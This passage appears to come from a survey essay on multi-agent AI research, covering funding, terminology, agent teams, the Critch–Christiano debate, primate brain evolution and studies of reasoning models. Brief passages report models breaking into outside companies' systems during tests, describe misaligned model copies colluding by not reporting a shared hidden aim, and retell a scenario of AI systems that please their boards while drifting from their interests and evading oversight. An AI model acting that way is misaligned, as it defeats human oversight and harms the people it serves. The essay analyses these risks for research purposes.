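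Some of the best-known failures since then also have little to do with how agents treat each other. Moltbook's leak came from one wrong database setting, a mistake that has exposed many ordinary websites. When models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, the main worry was what a model might do to outsiders.

Some researchers study imagined failures instead. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) describes a fictional withdrawn fourteen-year-old called Peter, whose school desk, cafeteria tray, phone, bed and bedroom lamp all contain agents. In one version of the story, the phone's agent is 90% confident that Peter is just socialising online, while the bed's agent is 90% confident that something is wrong. A platform's terms prevent the phone's agent from sharing its evidence, and health-data rules prevent the bed's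 agent from sharing its own. The agents vote two against two with one abstention, and Peter gets no help. In another version, a hacked speaker joins the group and keeps reporting a concern of 20%. Averaged with the tray's 85%, this gives 52.5%, which is too low to trigger action.

All these agents have the four abilities in Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition, including social ability. The story makes it plausible that these abilities are not enough for a group to work. It doesn't show how often real groups fail, and Ko and Jin offer it only as a way to find open questions. Failures have probably helped keep attention on the subject, but they are unlikely to have first drawn that attention.

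### Who pays for the research

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which has a philanthropic endowment, was supporting this field before most people had heard of AI agents. It seems to have helped one group of researchers stay together as the technology changed. Its 2025 report has 44 authors, including Joel Leibo, who led the work on sequential social dilemmas in 2017, and Kate Larson, who co-wrote the 2021 commentary in *Nature*.

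Larger public funding came later. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending nearly £50 million on a programme, described in *Scaling Trust*, to help agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. Its centrepiece is a planned arena, a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and teams will compete for prizes worth several million pounds in total. The arena could be very useful, since most experiments so far have used either toy games or markets without real machines and customers.

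ARIA's call for proposals (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. Some grants pay for open-source tools, such as tools that help agents negotiate or that verify what agents have done. Others pay for basic research that would replace test results with mathematical guarantees. In Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), Obadia, the programme's director, discussed agents with different interests, so the programme is not only about teams of agents with one owner.

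The deadline for that call was 24 March 2026, so its grants can't explain a rise in interest that was already visible in 2025. Few of the projects can have finished by the end of 2026. The programme looks more like a response to the spread of agents than a cause of that interest. It may well produce a second wave of papers, though, partly because applicants tend to describe their work in a funder's terms. Governments have also taken up the subject in other ways. For example, the US standards institute NIST has an initiative on standards for AI agents.

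AI companies probably have more influence than any funder. They decide what agents can do and hold records of what agents have done. An outside researcher who wants to study a real market of agents has to build one or get permission to look at somebody else's.

### Old ideas under a new name

Researchers who had worked on agents for decades had mixed feelings about this attention. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, asks whether the field is repeating earlier work. Psychologists used "agentic" for people who act intentionally and take charge of their lives. Technology companies now use "agentic AI" for programs that act on their own and sometimes call groups of them "multiagentic". Botti argues that these are the same agents and multi-agent systems that Wooldridge, Jennings and others defined in the 1990s. The older field has had communication standards since 1996 and its main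 conference since 2002, and it had a large European programme in the late 2000s on how agents reach agreements. Botti believes researchers had partially solved the problems of coordinating many AI systems by 2010.

Botti is right that the new terms relabel older ideas, and "partially solved" is fair if it refers to agents that engineers designed for the purpose. But interest grew recently because the programs became useful to people outside research. Relabelling doesn't explain that timing, since the ideas had been in textbooks for decades before a card company wrote a payment protocol for agents.

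In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) make a more constructive case for the older work and admit that their own community failed to communicate it. They list ten ideas from multi-agent research and judge how far agentic AI has taken up each. Four appear in weak form; agents communicate, for example, but in improvised natural language. The other six, including negotiation, reputation, voting and institutions, are absent or nearly so.

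Some of these judgments soon became outdated. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments and in Anthropic's market did little except negotiate. But they bargained in free text, without the procedures that negotiation researchers had developed, so the complaint about unused theory is still partly justified.

### Which older results still hold

Neither Botti nor Dignum and Dignum test how well the old ideas work with language models, so anyone sorting those ideas has to rely mostly on the assumptions behind each result.

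Results about incentives should carry over best to AI agents, because they depend on payoffs and not on how an agent works inside. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidding the true value is never worse than any other bid, whether the rivals are people, simple scripts or language models. Suppose a delivery slot is worth £10 to the shop chain. If the best rival bid is £8, the chain's agent can bid £10, win the slot for £8 and gain £2. A higher bid would change nothing, and a bid below £8 would lose the slot. If the best rival bid is £12, a £10 bid loses and costs nothing, while a £13 bid wins the slot for £12, a loss of £2.

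The proof does not show that a language model will bid £10. An agent whose instructions stress how badly the chain needs the slot might bid £13. Game theory still describes which moves are advantageous, but someone has to test whether a given model makes them.

Lessons about dividing work also still apply, including that sensible local choices can add up to a poor plan. Language models improve on the original Contract Net mainly because they can bid on tasks that aren't described in a fixed format.

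Guarantees that depend on an agent's inner design do not carry over to language models. Many older agents used a belief–desire–intention design, which stored their beliefs, goals and current commitments separately. An engineer could check that each action served a goal and that the agent would drop a goal that became impossible. A language model has no such separate records to inspect. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that books trips to conferences. It may choose sensible flights one time and the next time pick a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. A good record gives some confidence in the next booking but does not guarantee that it will be sensible.

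The same goes for guarantees about communication. Suppose you want to avoid a guest who is visiting your university, and your agent asks the host's agent when the guest will arrive. You want the host's agent to answer only if it can look up the time, and not to ask the guest and mention you as the reason. The older formal languages had different message types for these two requests. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary English, although a careful sender can spell it out.

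Reputation and repeated dealing can keep selfish agents honest, but only if others can link a cheat to its past behavior. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheat that can return under a new name meets a trusting partner every time and is never punished for its earlier cheating. On a site like the early Moltbook, where a short script could create any number of accounts, the threat of losing a good reputation would have done almost nothing to deter cheating. The mathematical results still hold, but they depend on a reliable way to tell agents apart, which designers of closed systems could take for granted.

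Dignum and Dignum suggest combining the two traditions. A conventional agent would hold the goals and check the results, and a language model would handle the practical details. In the travel example, the conventional agent could reject any return flight that leaves before the conference ends. This seems promising for tasks where someone can state in advance what a good result looks like. It would help much less in a negotiation, where much of the skill is in judging the other side.

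### Whether anyone can measure the turn

The change of vocabulary makes it hard to measure how far research has moved. Raw counts of papers are nearly useless, because a topic's output could have doubled in two years without its share of all papers growing. The preprint server arXiv, where many computer science papers first appear, reported in October 2026 that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. AI tools that help write papers are probably part of the reason.

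Some small areas have grown much faster than that. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on personal assistants that affect people other than their users. It found two papers from 2023, three from 2024, 15 from 2025 and 38 from 2026 up to its September cut-off. But these assistants hardly existed in 2023, and research on almost any new product would show similar growth.

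Petrova and colleagues measure the share of computer science works that use the phrase "agentic AI", so overall growth in the number of works does not inflate their figures. The phrase appeared in about 273 of every 100,000 works in 2025 and about 807 of every 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. However, these figures track the use of a phrase, so they include papers about a single agent working alone, and they rise when authors who would once have written "multi-agent system" switch to the newer term.

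AAMAS, the conference that Botti mentions, has the opposite weakness, in that its subject has stayed much the same but it covers only one community. The foundation IFAAMAS, which organises the conference, gives the figures in its *Proceedings of the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2024) and its *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025 and 2026).

| Year | Papers reviewed | Submissions on coordination, institutions, norms and ethics |
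|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 847 | 21 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | 54 |
| 2026 | 1,359 | 53 |

The number of papers reviewed for AAMAS rose by 60% in two years. The 2026 meeting drew a record of more than 950 participants, according to Cyprus Conferences' *AAMAS 2026* (2026). AI as a whole grew faster. AAAI's general AI conference reviewed nearly twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2025, while AAMAS reviewed only a third more.

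Submissions to AAMAS on coordination and institutions also stopped rising after 2025. The earlier jump came when the conference redrew its subject areas, so it may not reflect a change in what people study. In 2026 the organisers added an area for "Generative and Agentic AI", which attracted 191 submissions, and some of these may well be about coordination. Many researchers who work on language-model agents probably also send their papers to larger machine-learning conferences, which AAMAS's figures don't cover.

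Nobody seems to have published a sound measure of the share of AI papers each year that study several interacting agents. This would require taking a random sample of AI papers from each year and having readers judge every paper by the same fixed definition.

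## The view that social skill will follow from better individual models

Some researchers and programmers expect individual models to become good at dealing with others as they improve, so they see little need for a separate science of machine societies. The most ambitious version of this view is a theory of learning from DeepMind.

### Other agents as part of the environment

Silver and colleagues begin with how reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment. The agent is only the part that makes decisions. The environment is everything else, including the agent's body, if it has one, and any people or other agents it meets. At every step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures progress towards a goal, and chooses an action. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

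When an agent's reward depends on what others do, it will usually collect more if it can anticipate and influence them. An agent that keeps getting better at collecting that reward must therefore also get better at dealing with others, so nobody has to define social intelligence or train for it separately. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has a reason to bluff about where it hid its nuts, and a robot whose only reward is a clean kitchen has a reason to encourage young children to make less mess. A purchasing agent rewarded for cheap paper and prompt delivery should learn to notice when a supplier is in a hurry.

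Researchers have often treated social intelligence as the problem of finding an equilibrium. Silver and colleagues think maximizing reward can be a better goal, partly because real opponents make mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an agent that learns this and always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose only a quarter. Maximizing reward also gives a clear answer when there are several equilibria, as on the narrow road. An agent that has learned that 70% of oncoming drivers keep left will keep left too.

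### What the argument assumes about training

This only works if the environment repeatedly demands the ability and the agent keeps learning from its own trial and error. Silver and colleagues doubt that a fixed data set is enough. They point out that a large data set of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

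Today's language models only partly meet these conditions. Developers first train a model to predict human text, which contains a lot of haggling, flattery and argument. They then use reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming tasks that the model does alone. By Silver and colleagues' reasoning, this second stage should teach a model to deal with other agents only as far as the tasks require.

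Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. His complaint has some merit, because if a trained agent is socially inept, a defender can always reply that its environment didn't demand social skill. The claim becomes testable only if someone says in advance what an environment demands and then checks whether agents learn it. Silver and colleagues offer some evidence, mainly that the program AlphaZero developed a wide range of skills in Go and chess when its only reward was for winning. But those are games of pure conflict between two players, so they cover very little of social life.

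Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward can explain social intelligence. He traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the economist's picture of people as calculating maximisers, and to radical behaviourism, which explains behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had already answered the comparison with behaviourism by noting that their agents can build up and use an internal state, such as a memory of how a supplier behaved last year. The comparison with economics is also less damaging than it sounds, because maximising reward could be a good method for building machines even if it describes people poorly.

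The more serious problem is that the argument concerns social skill and barely addresses collective intelligence. Silver and colleagues define social intelligence as understanding and interacting effectively with others, and they judge effectiveness from one agent's point of view. A buyer that maximises its reward in a single prisoner's dilemma will defect, however well it understands the supplier. DeepMind's own apple-gathering experiment had produced a similar result in 2017, when agents with larger networks fired at each other more.

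This is why Dafoe and his co-authors expected AI to keep improving but doubted that cooperation would follow as a by-product. According to the University of Waterloo's summary of their commentary, they call for research on cooperative games, norms and social tools. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, gave a partial reply in the Alignment Newsletter. He shared the goal but was unsure that training many agents together was the best way to reach it. He thought it might be better to train a large language model first and then fine-tune it to cooperate, using human judgments of its behaviour. The individual model remains central in this approach, but developers still have to train it specifically for cooperation.

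### Why one agent with the full context may beat a team

Programmers have a more practical reason to prefer single agents. Splitting a job among several agents leaves each one with only part of the context, which is the text an agent can use to decide what to do next, such as its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions.

Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), he imagines a main agent that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. It assigns the background to one helper and the bird to another. The first helper misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent has to combine the two. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares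 this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it on.

Sending both helpers the original request is not enough, because its meaning may depend on a long conversation with the user and on what the main agent found when it divided up the work. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what each agent has done. Even then, two helpers working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles. Every action involves small unwritten decisions. If two helpers make 20 such decisions that have to match, and each pair has a 95% chance of matching, the chance that all 20 match is about 36% (0.95^20).

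In 2025, Yan proposed using a single agent that does everything in sequence. If the record grows too long for the model to read, a second model can compress it into the main events and decisions. Yan also gave an example of better models making a division of labour unnecessary. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change to a file and a small model carry it out. The small model often made mistakes when the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model more often did both.

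Human engineers also work in parallel, and they settle conflicts by talking. Yan thought agents could not yet do this reliably, but expected the ability to "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people. Few builders have stated the individual-model view more directly.

### How Cognition revised its advice

Ten months later, Cognition was using several agents at once. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this works as long as only one agent writes the code and the others advise. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews each set of changes that Devin proposes and finds an average of two bugs per set, about 58% of them severe.

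The reviewer works best if it shares no context with the programming agent, which is in tension with the earlier rule that agents should share everything. Yan gives two reasons. A reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions can question a bad idea that the programming agent accepted. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, a problem called context rot, and the programming agent has read a great deal after hours of work. The programming agent still needs its fuller context to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on.

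Another experiment let a cheap, fast model consult a stronger one when it got stuck. This didn't work well, because the weaker model was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairing two strong models, Claude and GPT, brought real gains on the hardest problems. Cognition also now has a managing Devin that hands parts of large projects to other Devins. At first the managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read, and assumed their helpers had context that only the managers had. Helpers did not pass on discoveries that affected other helpers. Yan's explanation is that nobody had trained the models in environments where they needed to.

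The prediction that teamwork would improve without dedicated work was therefore about half right. Yan writes that models have become much better at summarising their context for collaborators, and this seems to have come from general progress. But each of the managers' faults took dedicated work to fix, and Cognition plans to train future models for this kind of exchange. This fits Silver and colleagues' theory quite well, since the models lacked skills that their training had not required, but it fits less well with the hope that training agents to work alone, or with one person, will be enough.

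All this comes from a company with products to sell, and Yan does not report how many bugs a single agent would find with the same amount of computing. Yan still calls large, unstructured groups of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". The impressive demonstrations with many agents, such as building a web browser, had a simple test of success that most software lacks. OpenAI's proof with about 10,000 agents also had one, because a computer could check it.

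The engineering case also applies only to agents with one owner. The shop chain does not want its supplier to know the highest price it would pay, so no single agent could hold the full context of a sale between them. A supporter of single agents could sensibly advise each firm to use one good agent of its own, but that leaves open how the two agents should deal with each other.

### The case for aligning single systems first

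Some safety researchers prioritize improving individual systems because they doubt that rules can make up for bad members. Somebody has to monitor a group of agents, judge disputes and enforce the verdicts. If misaligned agents do this work, more rules will not help much. If people do it, agents much more capable than people may find ways around their oversight.

Human institutions can manage with untrustworthy members. A bank doesn't need honest clerks if each clerk's work goes to an auditor who has the skill to spot a theft and gains nothing from it. Copies of one model may not provide such an independent check, because they may share the same flaw. Cognition's reviewer shows that one agent can catch another's honest mistakes even when both use the same model, but a copy that shared another's hidden aim would have no reason to report it.

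Copies of one model look much safer if they are aligned. Copies that all do what the same principal wants have no conflict of interest. They can still coordinate badly, as the agents in the Beer Game did despite sharing a goal. Their aims also conflict when they serve different principals, as they would if the shop chain and its supplier both used the same model.

The number of agents also affects how well aligned each one has to be. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gives the example of a million operations, any of which could cause a disaster. For even a 55% chance that none of them does, each one has to be about 99.99994% safe. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Copies of one model would tend to fail together, which would make failures rarer but much larger.

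### Critch and Christiano

The best debate about whether to start with single systems was online, between Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems it deals with. Most alignment research concerned one person and one system, which Critch thought was inadequate for preventing disasters on the scale of human extinction. Critch also scored each area by how much new work in it would help, and called the scores entirely subjective.

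| Research area | People | AI systems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what a person wants) | one | one | 1/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | none | many | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | many | one | 7/10 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | one | one | 8/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | many | many | 8/10 |

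Critch had mixed views on research on groups of agents. The score for multi-agent reinforcement learning was only 2, because Critch expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation could help such machines cooperate with each other and leave people out.

Christiano replied that if researchers can align one system with one person, there are some obvious ways to extend this to a whole society. A firm or a government could use the same methods to align AI with the organisation. Agents that represent different people could also deal with each other through existing markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that many of these institutions need improvement, and thought that improving them was among the most important things anyone could do. But Christiano doubted that this was mainly a job for computer scientists, and asked which risks technical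 research on groups would reduce.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful servant does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its decline. An AI system has to fit into society as well as serve its user. Others must be able to see what it is doing and that it is fair, or it will cause disputes and competitive pressure.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch then tried to show how this could end in disaster. In the main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that automate faster outcompete the rest and trade increasingly with each other. Regulators can't keep up, and boards lose track of whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The ending is the same when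 Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that adapt instead of being replaced. The cause in each version is competitive pressure, which continues regardless of which company or machine takes each step, so aligning or shutting down one of them would not be enough.

Christiano objected that the systems in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned system that saw disaster coming would tell its board. A system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch replied that the boards would loosen control. Each would tell its system to check in less often, because checking in is slow and rivals have stopped doing it. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but would fail to agree to do it.

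A lot depends on how much ground firms lose by caring about people when their competitors don't. Christiano thought they would lose very little. If firms on average reinvest 99% of their earnings, while one firm reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people, Christiano estimated that this firm's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller, about 31%. Critch worried more that firms seeking influence would copy the most ruthless methods around them, spreading those methods even among firms with better aims.

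Another participant suggested that aligned systems could work out how to cooperate on their own, leaving little for people to solve once each system is aligned. This is plausible if the systems become very capable before anything goes badly wrong. It is less reassuring about the years before that, when companies may already rely on agents that are useful but poor at bargaining. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

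Christiano seems right about the story as Critch first told it, since it's hard to see why a system that really served its owners would help use up their drinking water. But alignment alone doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma between the shop chain and its supplier, where two obedient agents still cheat each other. Christiano's answer relies on markets and governments, with their contracts and courts, and people had to build those, so his position is closer to the view that cooperation needs design than it first appears. The main disagreement is about whether existing institutions will cope and who should improve them. Neither man thought the other's kind of work was useless.

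Critch has kept to this position. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, from 2024, he argues that without some model of how society will use purely technical research, nobody can tell whether it will help people. David Krueger, who has written with Critch, argues in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that aligning AI with its developers could concentrate power in very few hands, while aligning it with its users could lead to something like anarchy. Krueger also expects partial success to be dangerous, because companies will be tempted to deploy systems that are aligned enough to be useful but not yet trustworthy.

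### What the view predicts

If social skill follows from better individual models, more capable models should do better among other agents even without training for it. A single agent should also do about as well as a team on tasks that fit within one agent's context, though Yan's experience suggests that reviewing will be an exception. A fair test has to give the single agent and the team the same amount of computing, because five agents that beat one may only have done five times as much work.

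If Silver and colleagues are right, training among other agents should improve an agent's social skill a good deal, and that skill should carry over to partners it has never met. An agent that works well only with its training partners has learned a convention rather than a general social skill.

If the safety argument is right, a group's serious failures should usually be traceable to an incompetent or misaligned agent, and replacing that agent with a better one should help more than changing the rules. If a group of capable, obedient agents still left all their principals worse off, that would be evidence against the argument.

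If capable agents cheated each other in one-off deals, that would be evidence against the view that capability alone makes agents cooperate. It would not refute Silver and colleagues, because cheating earns more reward in such deals.

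## The view that intelligence is social by nature

Other researchers disagree with the individual-model view, arguing that individual minds became intelligent by living in groups and still get most of their knowledge from other people. Many conclude that more capable AI will come from building societies of agents rather than from making one model ever larger. They draw on research in biology, anthropology and psychology, much of it older than language models. That research is mostly about how humans and other animals became intelligent, and its implications for engineers are much less clear.

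### Why apes are cleverer than they seem to need to be

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked what apes use their reasoning ability for in the wild. Apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory, but Humphrey, a psychologist, knew of no wild chimpanzee that had used its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. Chimpanzees do catch termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying others. The gorillas Humphrey watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. This was puzzling because evolution doesn't usually preserve an ability that animals never use.

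Humphrey's answer was that primates use their intelligence on each other. In his reading, Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A monkey that wants to change another monkey's behaviour has to plan ahead like a chess player, because the other can respond. It benefits from keeping the group together, since the young learn from the old, but also from outmanoeuvring other members. If the cleverest animals leave the most offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last. Humphrey expected this process to stop when social disputes took up too much time.

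Humphrey proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". But this intellect belongs to individual animals, and much of it consists of outwitting the others. The theory explains why individuals would evolve social skill but gives little reason to expect collective intelligence.

### Brain size, group size and diet

In the 1990s, Robin Dunbar developed a testable version of this idea, now known as the social brain hypothesis. Animals in larger groups have more relationships to keep track of, so they should need larger brains. Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those with larger groups tended to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

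DeCasien and colleagues challenged this in 2017 with data on 144 primate species, finding that diet predicted brain size but measures of social life did not. *Why big brains?*, a 2021 comparison of primates and carnivores, partly supports their finding. Diet appeared in all of its best-fitting models for primates, but two measures of sociality were also linked to the size of the whole brain.

The most detailed reply is by Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Closely related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so researchers can't treat them as independent cases. The standard correction for this, which DeCasien and colleagues used, implicitly assumes that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. But a species that recently began to live in large groups may still have a brain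 that suits small ones. Grabowski and colleagues instead used a model in which brain size moves gradually towards the size that suits the species' current diet and social life.

In this model, more complex social lives went with larger brains, and leaf-eating went with smaller ones. Grabowski and colleagues suspect that digesting leaves takes a lot of energy, so less is available for the brain, whereas the older idea was that animals need to be clever to find fruit. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. Body size alone explains about 80% of the total variation, so diet and social life together explain roughly another 6%.

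The pattern is weaker outside primates. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found no link between sociality and overall brain size in carnivores, although more social species had a relatively large cerebrum. Bears live mostly alone but have large brains for their size. For primates, however, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) points to evidence that the main brain changes were in regions associated with social cognition.

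Social life therefore probably helped enlarge primate brains, but it wasn't the only cause. Evans and colleagues overstate the case when they write that primate intelligence grew with group size and "not habitat difficulty". Brain size is also only a rough proxy for intelligence.

### Knowledge, argument and the ability of groups

The psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a "cultural ratchet" attributes more of intelligence to the group. People learn what earlier generations worked out and add to it, so knowledge builds up without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. The argument fits language models well because they learn from the written part of this accumulated knowledge.

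Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber apply a similar idea to reasoning, arguing that it evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. This would explain why people easily think of reasons for what they already believe. Suppose a manager at the shop chain wants to switch to a new paper supplier. She quickly thinks of five reasons to switch, and a colleague who likes the old supplier quickly finds flaws in them. The manager's bias would be a serious fault if she decided alone, but in a discussion it helps the two of them efficiently divide the work of finding arguments for and against.

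*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) extends this theory to AI, on the grounds that nothing in it depends on biology. It argues that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in principle match a single "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. This depends on the members making different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 70% of the time. People have some independence because they have led different lives, while copies of one model have much less.

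The most direct evidence that groups have an ability of their own comes from Anita Woolley and colleagues, who gave human groups a variety of tasks in 2010. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. According to *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024), this "collective intelligence factor" accounted for 43% of performance.

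Bingley and colleagues object that the factor measures how well a group reaches its goals, which may not help its members reach their own. A scientist who wants to be first author on many papers may do better in a fragmented laboratory than in a cohesive one that shares authorship evenly. Designers of artificial groups often ignore the members' interests. Bingley and colleagues quote one who says that swarm designers should assume agents that are "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid". That can work when one owner runs the whole swarm, but the shop chain would probably not want such an agent to represent it.

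### How the idea entered current AI

The claim that intelligence has a strong social component was already familiar in distributed AI by 1992. *No agent is an island* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023) revived it among people who build learning systems. The group, which included Joel Leibo of the apple-gathering experiments, criticised cognitive science and computer science for a "solipsistic" view that treats intelligence as a property of agents without any social context. They pointed to programs that had mastered the video games Capture-the-Flag and StarCraft II by training in structured populations of agents.

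A population helps because a program that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, it might learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. In a population that contains all three kinds of player, it has to cope with all of them at once. This is good evidence that agents can learn a lot from other agents. But although DeepMind trained its StarCraft program in a population, the finished program could play a match without the others.

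*AI Is Evolving*, a 2025 essay by the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, extends the idea to humanity as a whole, describing it as a superorganism whose intelligence is already collective. The essay also describes a single brain as a community, because its regions specialise and seem to learn to predict one another. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had earlier called the mind a society of simple agents. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika want AI systems that look more like growing social networks.

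This use of "social" is so broad that almost any complicated machine qualifies. Many language models, for example, already contain specialised sub-models, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. If one large model counts as a society, the prediction that powerful AI will be social rules out very little.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas made a more definite prediction in March 2026. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people dealing with perhaps trillions of AI agents. They think earlier leaps also came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. Intelligence would grow "like a city", with no single mind in charge, and they reject the idea of a "singularity" in which one machine improves itself until it has godlike powers. An agent with a hard problem could split into copies, give each a subtask and combine the results.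 A copy that got stuck could do the same, and the group would shrink again once it had solved the problem.

They conclude that engineers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, an approach they call institutional alignment. They also describe Moltbook as an early glimpse of this future, but this is weak support because very few of its agents ever had a conversation. Their best evidence about AI comes from experiments that Evans and Agüera y Arcas had published with three other researchers two months earlier.

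### Conversations inside reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models do well partly because their chains of thought resemble a conversation.

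They collected answers to 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For each, they also tested a model from the same family without the reasoning training. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours in each chain of thought: asking a question and then answering it, changing perspective, expressing conflict between perspectives (for example, "Wait, that can't be right") and reconciling them.

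The table shows the percentage-point difference between models in the share of chains of thought that showed each behaviour more than once. The comparison uses the same problems for each model and adjusts for length, since a longer text has more chances to show any behaviour.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
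| Change of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | no increase reported | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems, so they seem to be a real feature of how reasoning models write. However, the evidence for open conflict is less consistent than the word "debate" suggests.

Gemini also estimated how many distinct perspectives each text contained, and described each perspective's personality and expertise. The LessWrong commentary *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the published charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives and the others 1.4. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven perspectives. One proposed new wordings, and another objected when a wording added something not in the original.

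To check these judgments, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 human debates. Gemini matched 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates between two people, and 69% in debates among four. This shows that Gemini can tell speakers apart when they exist, but not that a chain of thought contains any. Gemini could presumably also divide one person's diary into a hopeful voice and a doubtful one.

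### What happened when the researchers changed the conversation

Kim and colleagues next tried to make a model more conversational. They used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a tool that separates the model's internal activity into 32,768 features. They chose a feature associated with surprise or realisation, which is active on words such as "Oh!". About 66% of the contexts that activated it were conversations.

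They then strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more common, as did checking results and going back to try another approach. When the researchers suppressed the feature, conversational behaviours became rarer and accuracy fell to 23.8%.

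Kim and colleagues doubled accuracy by strengthening one conversational feature out of 32,768. However, when they strengthened other conversational features chosen at random, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen non-conversational features. Much of the first feature's effect may therefore come from something more specific than conversation. If the model's ordinary reasoning depended mainly on conversation, one would also expect suppressing it to lower accuracy by more than 3 points.

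In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation appears without anyone asking for it. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Questions and conflicts became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly, while reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120 the model was writing "we", which the researchers interpreted as two personas recognising that they were a group. That interpretation seems too strong, since mathematicians routinely use "we" in single-author papers.

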